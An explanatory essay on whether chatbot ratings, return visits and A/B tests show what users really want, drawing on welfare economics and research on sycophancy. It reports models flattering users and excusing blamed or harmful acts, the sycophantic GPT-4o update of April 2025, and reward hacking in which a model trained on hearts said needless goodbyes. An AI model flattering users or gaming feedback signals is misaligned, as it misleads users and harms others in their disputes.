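# Do Ratings and Repeat Use Show What Chatbot Users Want? Revealed Choice and Reflective Interest

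## How do chatbot firms judge what users want?

A chatbot is a program that uses a language model to converse in ordinary language. The firm that runs the chatbot revises the model every few months and must decide each time whether the new version is better than the old one. It can check the model's answers to arithmetic problems, but most conversation has no answer key. Firms such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Meta, which runs chatbots inside Instagram and WhatsApp, therefore look at which replies users rate highly and how many users come back.

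Revealed preference is economists' term for the ranking of options that an observer infers from a person's choices. A person's reflective interest is what they would want for themselves if they were informed, unhurried and not acting on impulse, though accounts of it differ. The two often agree, but they may differ when a model is sycophantic. Sycophancy is a model's habit of agreeing with, praising or validating the user more than the facts warrant, and people can like a reply because it does this.

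Suppose a woman's friend calls off a holiday at short notice. The woman sends an angry message, and they stop speaking. She describes all this to a chatbot and asks who was right. She can choose between two models. The flattering model replies that she had every reason to be angry and that her friend owes her an apology. The candid model replies that her friend had a decent reason to cancel and that her message was harsh. She picks the flattering model, gives its reply a thumbs-up and returns the next evening. The firm's data now favour the flattering model, and the firm has to decide what to conclude from that.

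### What the signals record

A rating is a user's verdict on a reply, usually a tap on a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart. Users rarely give one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's assistant receive a heart. The hearts are concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and what the researchers call AI bonding, and users often give one as a warm way to end a conversation. Users also rate a reply before they have seen its effects. The woman rates the advice before she has talked to her friend, so her rating can't reflect how the advice affects the friendship.

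In a side-by-side choice, the user sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one. Unlike a lone thumbs-up, this gives the firm a direct comparison. ChatGPT showed users such pairs millions of times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). However, the choice only shows which of the two replies the user preferred at the moment of reading.

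An A/B test gives randomly chosen users different versions of the model and compares their behaviour. Because the assignment is random, the firm can attribute differences between the groups to the model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta ran such tests on the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each group typically received 10% of traffic for a week. Meta measured "engagement breadth" as the share of periods in the week in which a user engaged at all, averaged over all users. "Engagement depth" was the average total engagement among users who engaged at all. Seven of the eight models that Meta deployed after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The depth figure is harder to interpret because it leaves out everyone who never engaged, and a new model can change who those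 people are. The firm also learns only about the behaviour it has chosen to measure.

Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time. Han and colleagues counted users as retained if they were active 8 to 14 days after their first day, and tested whether first-day ratings predicted this. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These links are real but modest, given that ten points is an enormous rise when one message in a thousand gets a heart. They are also correlations. The analysis adjusted for factors such as the number of first-day prompts, but cheerful people who enjoy chatbots may both tap hearts and return.

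The remaining measures are time spent, return visits and subscriptions. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent, because a shorter visit often means the user got what they came for. It treats daily, weekly or monthly return as a sign of usefulness, and expects people whom ChatGPT helps to subscribe for the long term. The reasoning about time seems right, but it applies to return visits too. The woman may come back every evening because the conversations help, or because the quarrel is still unsettled and the chatbot is a pleasant place to go over it again. Subscribing is more deliberate than a tap because it costs money, but one payment covers help with spreadsheets as well as consolation. Cancellations are equally hard to interpret. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a report that subscriber defection remained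 a challenge for OpenAI, but a defection rate alone doesn't show why people left.

### How ratings enter training

Firms also use these signals to shape the next model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. People cannot score every reply, so engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the scores people would give.

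With side-by-side choices the usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which Nie and colleagues used on comparisons by trained annotators. The reward model assigns each reply a number r, and the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises a reply's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the choices people made. If 73% of users pick the flattering account of a quarrel over the candid one, the flattering reply ends up scoring about one point higher, and reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot more likely to give replies of that kind. The formula does not take into account why people made their choices.

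Single ratings work in a similar way. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples from Meta's assistant to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart. Across ten versions of the assistant, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. They then trained three chat models with the same weights for helpfulness and safety but a different weight on predicted hearts: 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They released all three in an A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each.

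Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one, while helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a chat, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the model trained most heavily on hearts. That model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means that a model raises its score without improving the quality the score was meant to measure. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the kinds of chat that would include a question about a quarrel with a friend.

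The fall in the helpfulness score does not show whether users were worse off, because the score came from a model trained on expert annotators' preferences. Han and colleagues argue that annotators who follow a firm's guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities. The needless goodbyes are harder to defend, whoever's priorities are used.

Nie and colleagues went further and judged that models of user signals, including thumbs-up, were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users often gave no thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question but gave one to the final answer, so the reward model learned to score long answers higher than questions. Thumbs-up were also concentrated at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common. Both biases would lead to worse advice about the quarrel, since a fair adviser would first need to ask what the friend had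 said. Meta kept the thumbs-up model only to help select training examples.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known misjudgement of user signals involved GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. According to the Journal report in Low, side-by-side choices heavily shaped the model from the start. Early versions trained on them improved little in science or reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models and vote. One person who worked on the model called the effect on daily users a "wow" bump. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

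OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory of past conversations, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that each change had looked beneficial alone. It initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

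OpenAI then reviewed the candidate. Its offline evaluations, the test sets it runs before any user sees a model, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide a launch measured sycophancy. The A/B tests looked good too. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which reports that one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

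Some staff who tested the model by hand disagreed. OpenAI writes that a few expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI had a warning and launched anyway, which the company says it did because of the positive signals from users.

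The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Over the weekend, users posted many examples on social media. Fortune describes one in which a person told ChatGPT that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet" and received enthusiastic encouragement. Another user asked, as a joke, about opening a soggy cereal cafe, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback. The rollback took about a day and restored the version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and the Times counts the March version among them, so the rollback did not give users a candid model.

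OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer account on 2 May, it added that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy, called the launch the wrong decision, and committed to blocking future launches over behaviour even when A/B results look good. In his commentary *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) argues that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let test results override its testers' judgement.

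OpenAI's claim that short-term feedback caused the problem is only partly convincing. HH had also done well on whether users came back daily, which covers more than a single reply, and complaints arrived within a weekend, so the problem didn't take months to notice. OpenAI's other explanation, that it wasn't testing for sycophancy, fits the timing better.

Complaints are user behaviour just as thumbs-up ratings are, so OpenAI had one user signal in favour of the update and another against it, and had to decide which to trust. The A/B test was better evidence in one respect, because its participants were chosen at random. The complaints came from what the Times calls OpenAI's "most vocal" users, and neither the company nor the newspaper says how many there were. But someone who posts a screenshot is judging the model's conduct, often after seeing other people's screenshots, while someone who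 taps a thumbs-up is reacting to praise of their own idea. Flattery may also be harder to spot for the woman asking about her friend, who has a good deal at stake, than for the user with the cereal cafe, who had nothing at stake. Complaints are not always directed against flattery, however. Fortune (2026) reports that some of the 0.1% of users who still used GPT-4o every day protested at its retirement in early 2026.

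### Choice against reflection

OpenAI continued to use user signals after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, according to the Journal report, Altman asked for "better use of user signals". A spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review. Whether that balance is right depends on what the signals are evidence of, which is disputed.

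One side takes choice as the best guide to what people want, a position with a long history in economics. The woman knows how long the friendship has lasted, what the friend has done before, and whether she wants a verdict tonight or just some comfort before bed. The firm knows almost none of this. If it overrides her choice, it replaces her knowledge with its own guess, and it does so for hundreds of millions of people at once. OpenAI gives a related reason for having its models follow instructions even where some people would disagree with the result. It says that if models obeyed only what the company thought good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A firm that decides what is good for each user would take on a similar role in people's private lives.

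The other side starts from what people would endorse on reflection, and its best argument also rests on the woman's own aims. She wanted to know who was right, but the flattering model would have taken her side either way. Its reply is therefore no evidence of who was right, and she cannot see this from the reply itself. She gave a thumbs-up to a verdict she believed was honest, and she might well have withdrawn it had she known that her friend could get the same support from the same model. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. In August 2025 it wrote that it was working on better ways to tell whether ChatGPT is useful in the long run, not just whether people like a reply when they read it. It also wrote that a user who asks whether to leave a boyfriend should get help thinking it through rather than a ready answer. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from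 October 2026, asks models to understand people's intentions and values where instructions don't cover a situation.

The argument from reflection is strongest when the woman does not know what kind of model she is using. If the firm labels both models plainly, and she reads the labels and still picks the flattering one, someone who trusts choice will say that she has shown what she wants. Someone who trusts reflection has to explain why a fully informed choice, made on the evening of a quarrel, is still not what she would want on a calmer day.

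## When does a choice show what is good for the chooser?

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference theory, the idea that choices reveal what people want. At the time, economists explained purchases by assuming that people maximise utility, an unobservable measure of how well an option satisfies them. Samuelson started from the purchases themselves. If a shopper buys bundle A when she could have afforded bundle B, her purchase reveals a preference for A over B. The theory's weak axiom requires that she then never buy B when she can afford A. A stronger axiom also rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

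In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite record of purchases contains no such conflicts, some utility function fits all of it. The shopper then behaves as if she were maximising that function, and an economist can use it to predict what she will buy. But the function only restates her choices, and those can be consistent without being good for her. If the woman who quarrelled with her friend picks the flattering model every evening for a year, her record is consistent, but the firm still doesn't know whether she or the friendship is better off.

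Even consistent choices can hide what would be best for someone. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the economist Douglas Bernheim (2008) imagines a man who must either split a prize evenly with a partner or keep it all. He always splits it, because keeping it all would make him feel guilty. He might still be happiest if somebody else imposed the unfair split, because he would have the money without the guilt. We can't learn this from his choices, because he feels guilty whenever he chooses the unfair split himself. Similarly, a user might pick the candid model because choosing flattery feels weak, yet have a better evening if the app had supplied the flattering one. So a firm that relies on users' choices could err towards candour as well as flattery.

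Inferring that an option is better for someone because they chose it requires further assumptions. In a later article, Bernheim lists three that standard economics relies on: each person is the best judge of their own well-being, their judgements come from coherent and stable preferences, and they choose in order to benefit themselves. He rejects the second because, in his view, people often have no ready-made ranking. They weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and the weights can change with circumstances. He keeps the first assumption only where people understand their options.

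### The case for trusting choice

Consumer sovereignty is the principle that buyers' own choices, rather than an authority's opinion, should settle what is worth supplying. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Sunstein, 2020) traces the main argument for it, which is about knowledge, to John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek. Mill held that ordinary people know their own situation far better than anyone else can, and that a society which overrules them has to rely on general presumptions that may be wrong or may not fit the case. A firm that moved everyone to the candid model because most quarrels have two sides would be relying on such a presumption. It might not fit the woman's case, since her friend may be someone who cancels every time.

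People also differ in what they care about besides enjoyment. Sunstein describes a lawyer who finds winning rewarding but stressful and isn't particularly happy. A firm that judged her life by her mood would miss what she cares about. Similarly, one chatbot user may want a blunt verdict even if it hurts, while another may just want company.

Outsiders have their own tastes and motives too. Bernheim wonders whether economists who favour people's long-run plans over their momentary choices are successful workaholics who think everyone should be like them. A chatbot firm's motives are plainer. If it earns money from use, it has a reason to believe that whatever keeps users is good for them, and after a scandal it has a reason to believe the opposite. Bernheim also mentions in his 2008 paper that a general policy of deferring to choice may make people better off by improving governance, and that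 some people think choice deserves respect for its own sake.

*So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) presents the dispute as a fictional meeting at a technology company. A libertarian designer argues that if people keep watching cat videos, the algorithm must have got it right, because people who dislike the videos will stop. A colleague replies that the company knows how to exploit people's reward systems, so users will do whatever the algorithm nudges them to. As a safeguard, the designer then proposes asking users now and then whether they are doing what they most want to do, given their options. He expects addicts to say no. That question might detect compulsion, but it wouldn't detect a false belief. The woman would say yes, because she thinks she is getting an honest opinion.

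Sunstein accepts the argument from knowledge as a general rule, but adds that to choose well, people must also predict how they will feel, and they are often wrong about that. He therefore proposes that outsiders presume each person is the best judge of their own well-being, provided the person is adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias.

### What a thumbs-up and a return visit can show

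A choice is good evidence of what benefits the chooser when they have the relevant information, stable preferences and a real alternative, are free from pressure, and can see the consequences. Ratings and return visits meet these conditions to different degrees.

A thumbs-up is poorly informed, because the woman can't tell from one reply that the model sides with everyone. A return visit draws on more experience, since by then she has read several replies. But if the model took her side in all of them, she still has nothing to compare them with.

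Return visits are better evidence of a stable preference. Someone who comes back on ten different days has made ten choices, but if all ten came late at night after another bad exchange with the friend, they are closer to one repeated choice than to ten independent ones. The chatbot may also change what she wants. Sunstein notes that people do not always foresee shifts in their own preferences. A user whose chatbot has agreed with her for months might come to find ordinary disagreement hard to tolerate.

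Nobody forces users to rate a response or open an app, but there are milder kinds of pressure. Sunstein points to sellers who exploit their customers' biases, and he gives more weight to active choices than to passive ones that may only reflect inertia. Giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is an active choice, more so than opening an app because it has just sent a notification.

A more basic problem is that a user who gives a single reply a thumbs-up isn't choosing it over another reply. Bernheim makes a similar point about happiness surveys, where people choose words, not the thing the words describe, and their motive for choosing those words may be unclear. The same applies to the hearts that users of Meta's assistant tap to say goodbye.

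A user who returns to a chatbot chooses it over whatever else they could have done at that moment. In an A/B test, each user sees only one version, so no one chooses between the two. Suppose 62% of the first version's users return and 60% of the second's. The firm learns that slightly more people prefer the first version to their other options than prefer the second version to theirs. It does not learn whether any particular user would pick the first version over the second. Offering users both versions side by side would test this directly.

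A thumbs-up comes too early to reflect the consequences of the advice. A week later, the woman may have spoken to her friend, and if the advice went badly, she can stay away from the chatbot. Whether she returns can therefore reflect how things turned out, provided she connects the result with the advice. Collecting more data on ratings or repeat use wouldn't fix these problems, because a larger sample reduces random error but doesn't give users information or alternatives they lacked.

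### When choices conflict

Suppose the woman picks the flattering model at midnight after the quarrel, then on Monday morning makes the candid model her default in the app's settings. Her choices violate the weak axiom, so standard theory can't rank the two models for her. Some economists, including Robert Sugden, respond to such conflicts by no longer judging welfare by choice. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) still judge welfare by choice but don't require choices to be consistent.

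They describe a choice situation by two things. X is the set of options. The ancillary condition, d, is any feature of the situation that may affect behaviour but has no bearing on how good the options are, such as the time of choosing or which option carries the label "default". C(X, d) stands for whatever the person is willing to choose from X under d. The analyst also decides which situations count as evidence, and G stands for that collection. Option x then ranks above option y, written x P* y, under this condition:

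x P* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) in G that offers both x and y.

In words, x ranks above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

This ranking can't be circular. Suppose x ranked above y, y above z and z above x, and the person could choose any of the three. She would reject y because x was available, z because y was, and x because z was. She would then choose nothing, which contradicts the theory's assumption that she picks something from every set of options.

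Bernheim later proves that P* is the only ranking that meets three modest requirements:

- It contains no cycles.
- It places x above y whenever the person never chooses y with x available.
- If the person chose an option in a situation that counts as evidence, it never places that option below another that she could have had instead.

By the second requirement, any acceptable ranking includes everything in P*. If it also placed x above y where P* does not, the person must have chosen y in some situation where x was available, and the third requirement then rules out placing x above y.

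The woman chose the flattering model at midnight and the candid one on Monday. If both situations count, neither model ranks above the other for her, so the firm can't use her choices to defend moving her from one to the other as an improvement. One model may still be much better for her, but we can't tell which from her choices.

Other comparisons are still possible. If the app also offers a model that refuses to discuss personal disputes, and she never picks it when either of the others is available, both rank above it. Prices can also help. Bernheim gives the example of a man whose price for a pair of football tickets varies between $50 and $60 depending on how the choice is presented, and concludes that the tickets are worth an amount in that range to him. Suppose that on Monday the woman would pay up to $4 a month to have the candid model instead of the flattering one, while at midnight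 she would pay up to $2 a month for the reverse. The candid model is then worth between $2 less and $4 more to her than the flattering one. If the firm cut the candid model's monthly price by $3, she would choose it in both situations, so the discounted candid model would rank above the flattering one.

Bernheim and Rangel reject the idea that the Monday choice takes priority because setting a default is a choice about later choices. It is one more choice made at a distance from the event, so it can't show whether distance improves judgement. One observer may think that she is wiser on Monday, while another may think that she appreciates what comfort is worth only at midnight. Asking her which choice to follow would just add a third, made at another time and in another mood. Economists who study present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate rewards, often favour the plan made in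 advance, but they need a separate argument for doing so.

Counting her choices doesn't settle the question either. She may open the chatbot at midnight twenty times for every visit to the settings, so the count would favour flattery. But if the firm asked her every day for a month which default she wanted, most of her answers might favour candour. She may also think most clearly in a situation that rarely arises.

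The firm should first check that the two choices concern the same thing. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of a person's situation when they eat, not just as a condition under which they choose. Being upset seems similar, since a sympathetic reply may do more good for someone who is upset than for someone who is calm. If the Monday default also covers spreadsheets and recipes, the woman may want candour for those and comfort after a quarrel, in which case her choices don't conflict.

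The case would be different if she were choosing at midnight for the whole next month. Bernheim discusses a man who orders lunch a week ahead and may pick a sandwich or a salad depending on how hungry he is when he orders. His hunger at that moment doesn't affect which lunch will suit him a week later. Similarly, her anger tonight tells us little about what she will need in three weeks.

### What would disqualify a choice

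If the conflict is real, we can resolve it only by showing that one of the situations is unfit as evidence, and disapproving of what she chose doesn't show that. For Bernheim, a choice is a mistake only if the chooser misunderstood the options or their results, given the information available to her, and would have chosen differently without the misunderstanding. He and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only to the left and step into traffic coming from the right. Such a visitor wants to cross safely, hasn't noticed the car, and would have waited if he had.

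The firm could run a similar test on the woman. At midnight it asks her how often the flattering model sides with the person asking. Suppose she guesses half the time, but the true figure is 95%, so she has misunderstood what she is choosing. The firm then tells her the figure, still at midnight, and lets her choose again. If she switches to the candid model, her earlier choice was a mistake and no longer counts as evidence. Her remaining choices all favour the candid model, which now ranks above the flattering one. If she keeps the flattering model, her midnight choice still counts and still conflicts with her other choices.

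Monday's choice needs the same scrutiny. The app may have ticked the candid option by default and she never read it, or she may not have foreseen how a blunt reply would feel after a quarrel. Her later comments matter only if they point to a misunderstanding. "I thought it was weighing both sides" shows that she misunderstood what the chatbot was doing, while "I wish I'd used the candid one" may mean only that she has changed her mind.

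Informing people can also change their choices for the wrong reason. Bernheim describes an experiment on financial education that he ran with Ambuehl and Lusardi. They asked people to value pairs of equivalent investments, one described plainly and the other in terms of compound interest. For example, $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days is worth about the same as $24 paid in 15 days. The lesson improved people's understanding and raised the values they put on the compound-interest versions, which people tend to underestimate. But it did not improve their decisions overall, because they were responding to its motivational rhetoric rather than its substance. Similarly, a warning on the flattering model might only make users feel foolish for wanting sympathy. If they then switched to the candid model, that would not show that they had misunderstood anything.

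Sunstein would discount choices more readily than Bernheim. He would give less weight to choices that reflect present bias or undue optimism, and he accepts that some informed choices make a person's life worse on any plausible view of welfare. Bernheim regards most such objections to informed choices as differences of opinion about what makes a good life. Bernheim's stricter test for discounting choices seems better for a firm judging its own products, since a firm that could dismiss any choice it considered biased could dismiss whichever ones were inconvenient.

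### Why advice is a hard case

Bernheim distinguishes direct judgements, about things people want for their own sake, from indirect judgements about the means of getting them. He imagines Norma choosing between two closed boxes, a red one that holds apples and a yellow one that holds pears. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas. Her mistake is in her belief about the box, not her taste in fruit, and she will discover it as soon as she opens the box. A user who misunderstands a chatbot's advice may have no such easy way to find out.

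A user can judge a joke as soon as she has read it, because she already has what she came for. If she asked for computer code, she can run it. Advice about a quarrel is harder to judge, even after she has read it. She asked who was right because she couldn't tell, and for the same reason she may not be able to tell whether the answer is good. A thumbs-up given on the spot may therefore reflect how confident the reply made her feel rather than the quality of the advice.

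An invented case shows how far ratings can diverge from the quality of advice. Suppose users are in the wrong in half of their quarrels, and give a thumbs-up to every reply that takes their side and to no others. A flattering model that always takes their side gets a thumbs-up every time but is right only half the time. A candid model that is right 80% of the time, whoever is at fault, sides with users in 80% of the quarrels where they are right and 20% of those where they are wrong. That is half of all quarrels, so it gets half as many thumbs-up as the flattering model despite being right more often.

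Real users are more discerning than that. The woman can tell whether the reply misread her message or ignored something she had mentioned, so her rating is useful evidence about both. If she wanted comfort, she also knows whether she feels better. Sunstein doubts that direct and indirect judgements separate cleanly, because almost anything a person wants is also a means to something broader. Norma wants the apple for a good snack, and the snack for a good afternoon. A thumbs-up is similarly ambiguous. It may mean "I feel better" or "this is correct", and the woman is a much better judge of the first than of the second.

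She may learn more when she next talks to her friend, but she will see only the results of the advice she took. If she waits for the apology the flattering model said she deserved, and the friend never calls, she could decide that the advice was bad. But she could also decide that the friend never cared much about her, and go on trusting the model.

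## Why do users pick the chatbot that agrees with them?

A firm could let users try a flattering model alongside less flattering ones, then ask which they want to keep. When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran this test with 500 people in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, 54.6% picked the model that agreed with them.

Users may pick the agreeable model because they think it gives better advice. They may know it is only taking their side, but value feeling understood. Or they may choose what feels good right after a chat, and would choose differently the next morning. What the firm should do depends on the reason. Telling users how often the model agrees with people would help if they are mistaken about its advice, but not if they like being understood. If their choice reflects how they feel right after a chat, the firm should ask them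 later, when they are calmer.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Users get a lot of agreement from chatbots without choosing it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 language models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They included GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, so the results describe an earlier generation of chatbots.

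The researchers used three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 general requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other members vote on whether they were in the wrong. In all 2,000 cases, members had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The researchers then calculated the share of replies that endorsed the user's action, counting only replies that explicitly took a position.

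On general advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it far more often. The models also sided with 51% of the Reddit posters the forum had blamed, and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

Cheng and colleagues report that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. According to Stanford University (2026), where the team works, that figure covers the general advice and the Reddit posts. It seems to be a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio. The Decoder, a news site, reports that even the least agreeable model scored 38 points above the human rate of 39% on general advice. The human rate on the Reddit posts was zero, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. On general advice the average gap was 48 points, so the average model endorsed the user about 87% of the time.

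These rates leave out the many replies that took no position. For the median model, the figure for general advice is based on only 885 of 3,027 replies. Users may therefore often get an answer that doesn't judge them, but when a model does judge, it usually approves. The Reddit result is closest to the woman's quarrel with her friend. It shows that models excuse about half of the people whom a crowd would blame, but it doesn't measure how often they blame people who were in the right.

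### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read either a flattering reply that endorsed what the poster had done or one that followed the forum's verdict against them. The first experiment also varied the reply's tone, which was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with one of two models for eight turns.

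Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points.

| Experiment | Felt in the right | Willing to repair | Quality of reply | Would return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined quarrel, supposed writer varied (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
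| Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, flattered participants felt about 25% more in the right, were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. They also trusted it more. The effects on judgement were at most half as large as in the first experiment, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's.

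The evidence that flattery distorts judgement is strongest for the imagined quarrels, where the forum's verdict gives an outside standard and flattered readers moved away from it. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault, and the less flattering model criticised the user either way. A participant who was in the right had good reason to rate it lower. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The 13% is therefore the gap between praise and criticism, and a firm that replaced flattery with more balanced replies might lose less.

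*How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, from the University of Florida, distinguishes complimentary language from shifting an opinion to match the user's. In Cheng's first experiment, whose side the reply took affected how right people felt and whether they would return, but warm wording did not detectably change either. If that holds in real use, a firm can't make a candid model as popular as a flattering one just by making it friendlier. But participants read one reply about somebody else's quarrel, and warmth may matter more when the quarrel is their own.

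Flattery affects the other person in the quarrel too. Participants also wrote to the person they had fallen out with, and 75% of those who got the less flattering version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who were flattered. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. If the woman's message really was harsh, her friend may miss out on an apology. The friend doesn't rate the chatbot, so the firm's data would not show this harm even if the woman got exactly what she wanted.

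Criticism may account for part of the difference by making people contrite. In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering model with a neutral one. After a single conversation, flattered participants did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than those who used the neutral model. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that a neutral model would help the friend less than a critical one.

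### What users say they want and what they get

The main studies by Ibrahim and colleagues used the same kind of comparison. Their neutral model set out several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Both models ran on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Because that version tends to flatter, a second step removed any validating language from the neutral replies, which may have made them colder than a tactful friend's would be.

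In Study 1, 228 people described a personal situation on which they wanted advice. Some rated how important different kinds of support would be from someone close to them, and others rated the same support from an AI. People valued emotional support (understanding and care) and esteem support (validation and recognition of one's strengths) much more from a person, with d = 0.77 and d = 0.64 respectively. Here d is the gap between the two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and researchers often call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The gap for certainty about what to do next was smaller (d = 0.29). Practical advice and new perspectives mattered about equally from either source.

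In Study 2, 391 participants each discussed their situation with one of the two models and then rated what they received. Those who used the flattering model gave higher ratings for esteem support (d = 0.73), emotional support (0.54) and certainty (0.39). Ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not detectably differ. The flattering model therefore seemed to give people more of what participants in Study 1 had mainly looked for in friends.

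What people say they want from a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to what they will like. *The AI empathy paradox* describes a similar gap in research by Joshua Wenger and colleagues. Participants who could choose an empathetic response from either a human or ChatGPT picked the human 57% to 62% of the time. Yet people who said they preferred human responses rated the AI's replies as better at making them feel heard.

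In Study 3, 592 people chatted with a model and then thought about raising the same matter with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had chatted with the flattering model expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and were more inclined to feel that they had already talked about the matter enough (d = 0.26). Both effects are small, but the woman might skip a conversation with a sister who would have told her that the message was harsh.

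Study 4 ran for three weeks with 1,364 participants, who matched the US population on age, gender and ethnicity. Most had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging model, and a control group had none. The conversations were about doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so uncritical support could do harm.

Participants with the flattering model felt more understood after their conversations than the other groups. They also found the chats more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more ready to act on the advice. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the model kept no memory of earlier conversations. On average, people still leaned towards friends and family for advice, but the gap between friends and the AI was smaller with the flattering model than with the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

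Participants with the flattering model were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues link the lower satisfaction to participants comparing the people they knew with an AI that now seemed almost as understanding. That explanation is based on correlations within the trial, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure.

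Two other feared effects did not appear. Intellectual humility did not fall, and participants did not come to rate themselves higher against the average person. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* covers experiments on political topics in which flattery did raise these self-ratings and also made attitudes more extreme. In Study 4, general mood over the three weeks was no better or worse with the flattering model than with the others.

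### The choice between three models

Study 5 comes closest to the woman's decision. Each of its 500 participants described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three models, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, in random order. Participants saw only the labels Model A, Model B and Model C. They then picked the model they would most want to keep talking to.

The flattering model got 273 of 500 votes, when chance would give it about 167. The reported test statistic implies that the other two models got 125 and 102 votes, but it doesn't show which model got which total. The preference held across topics, and people did not simply pick the first model they had tried.

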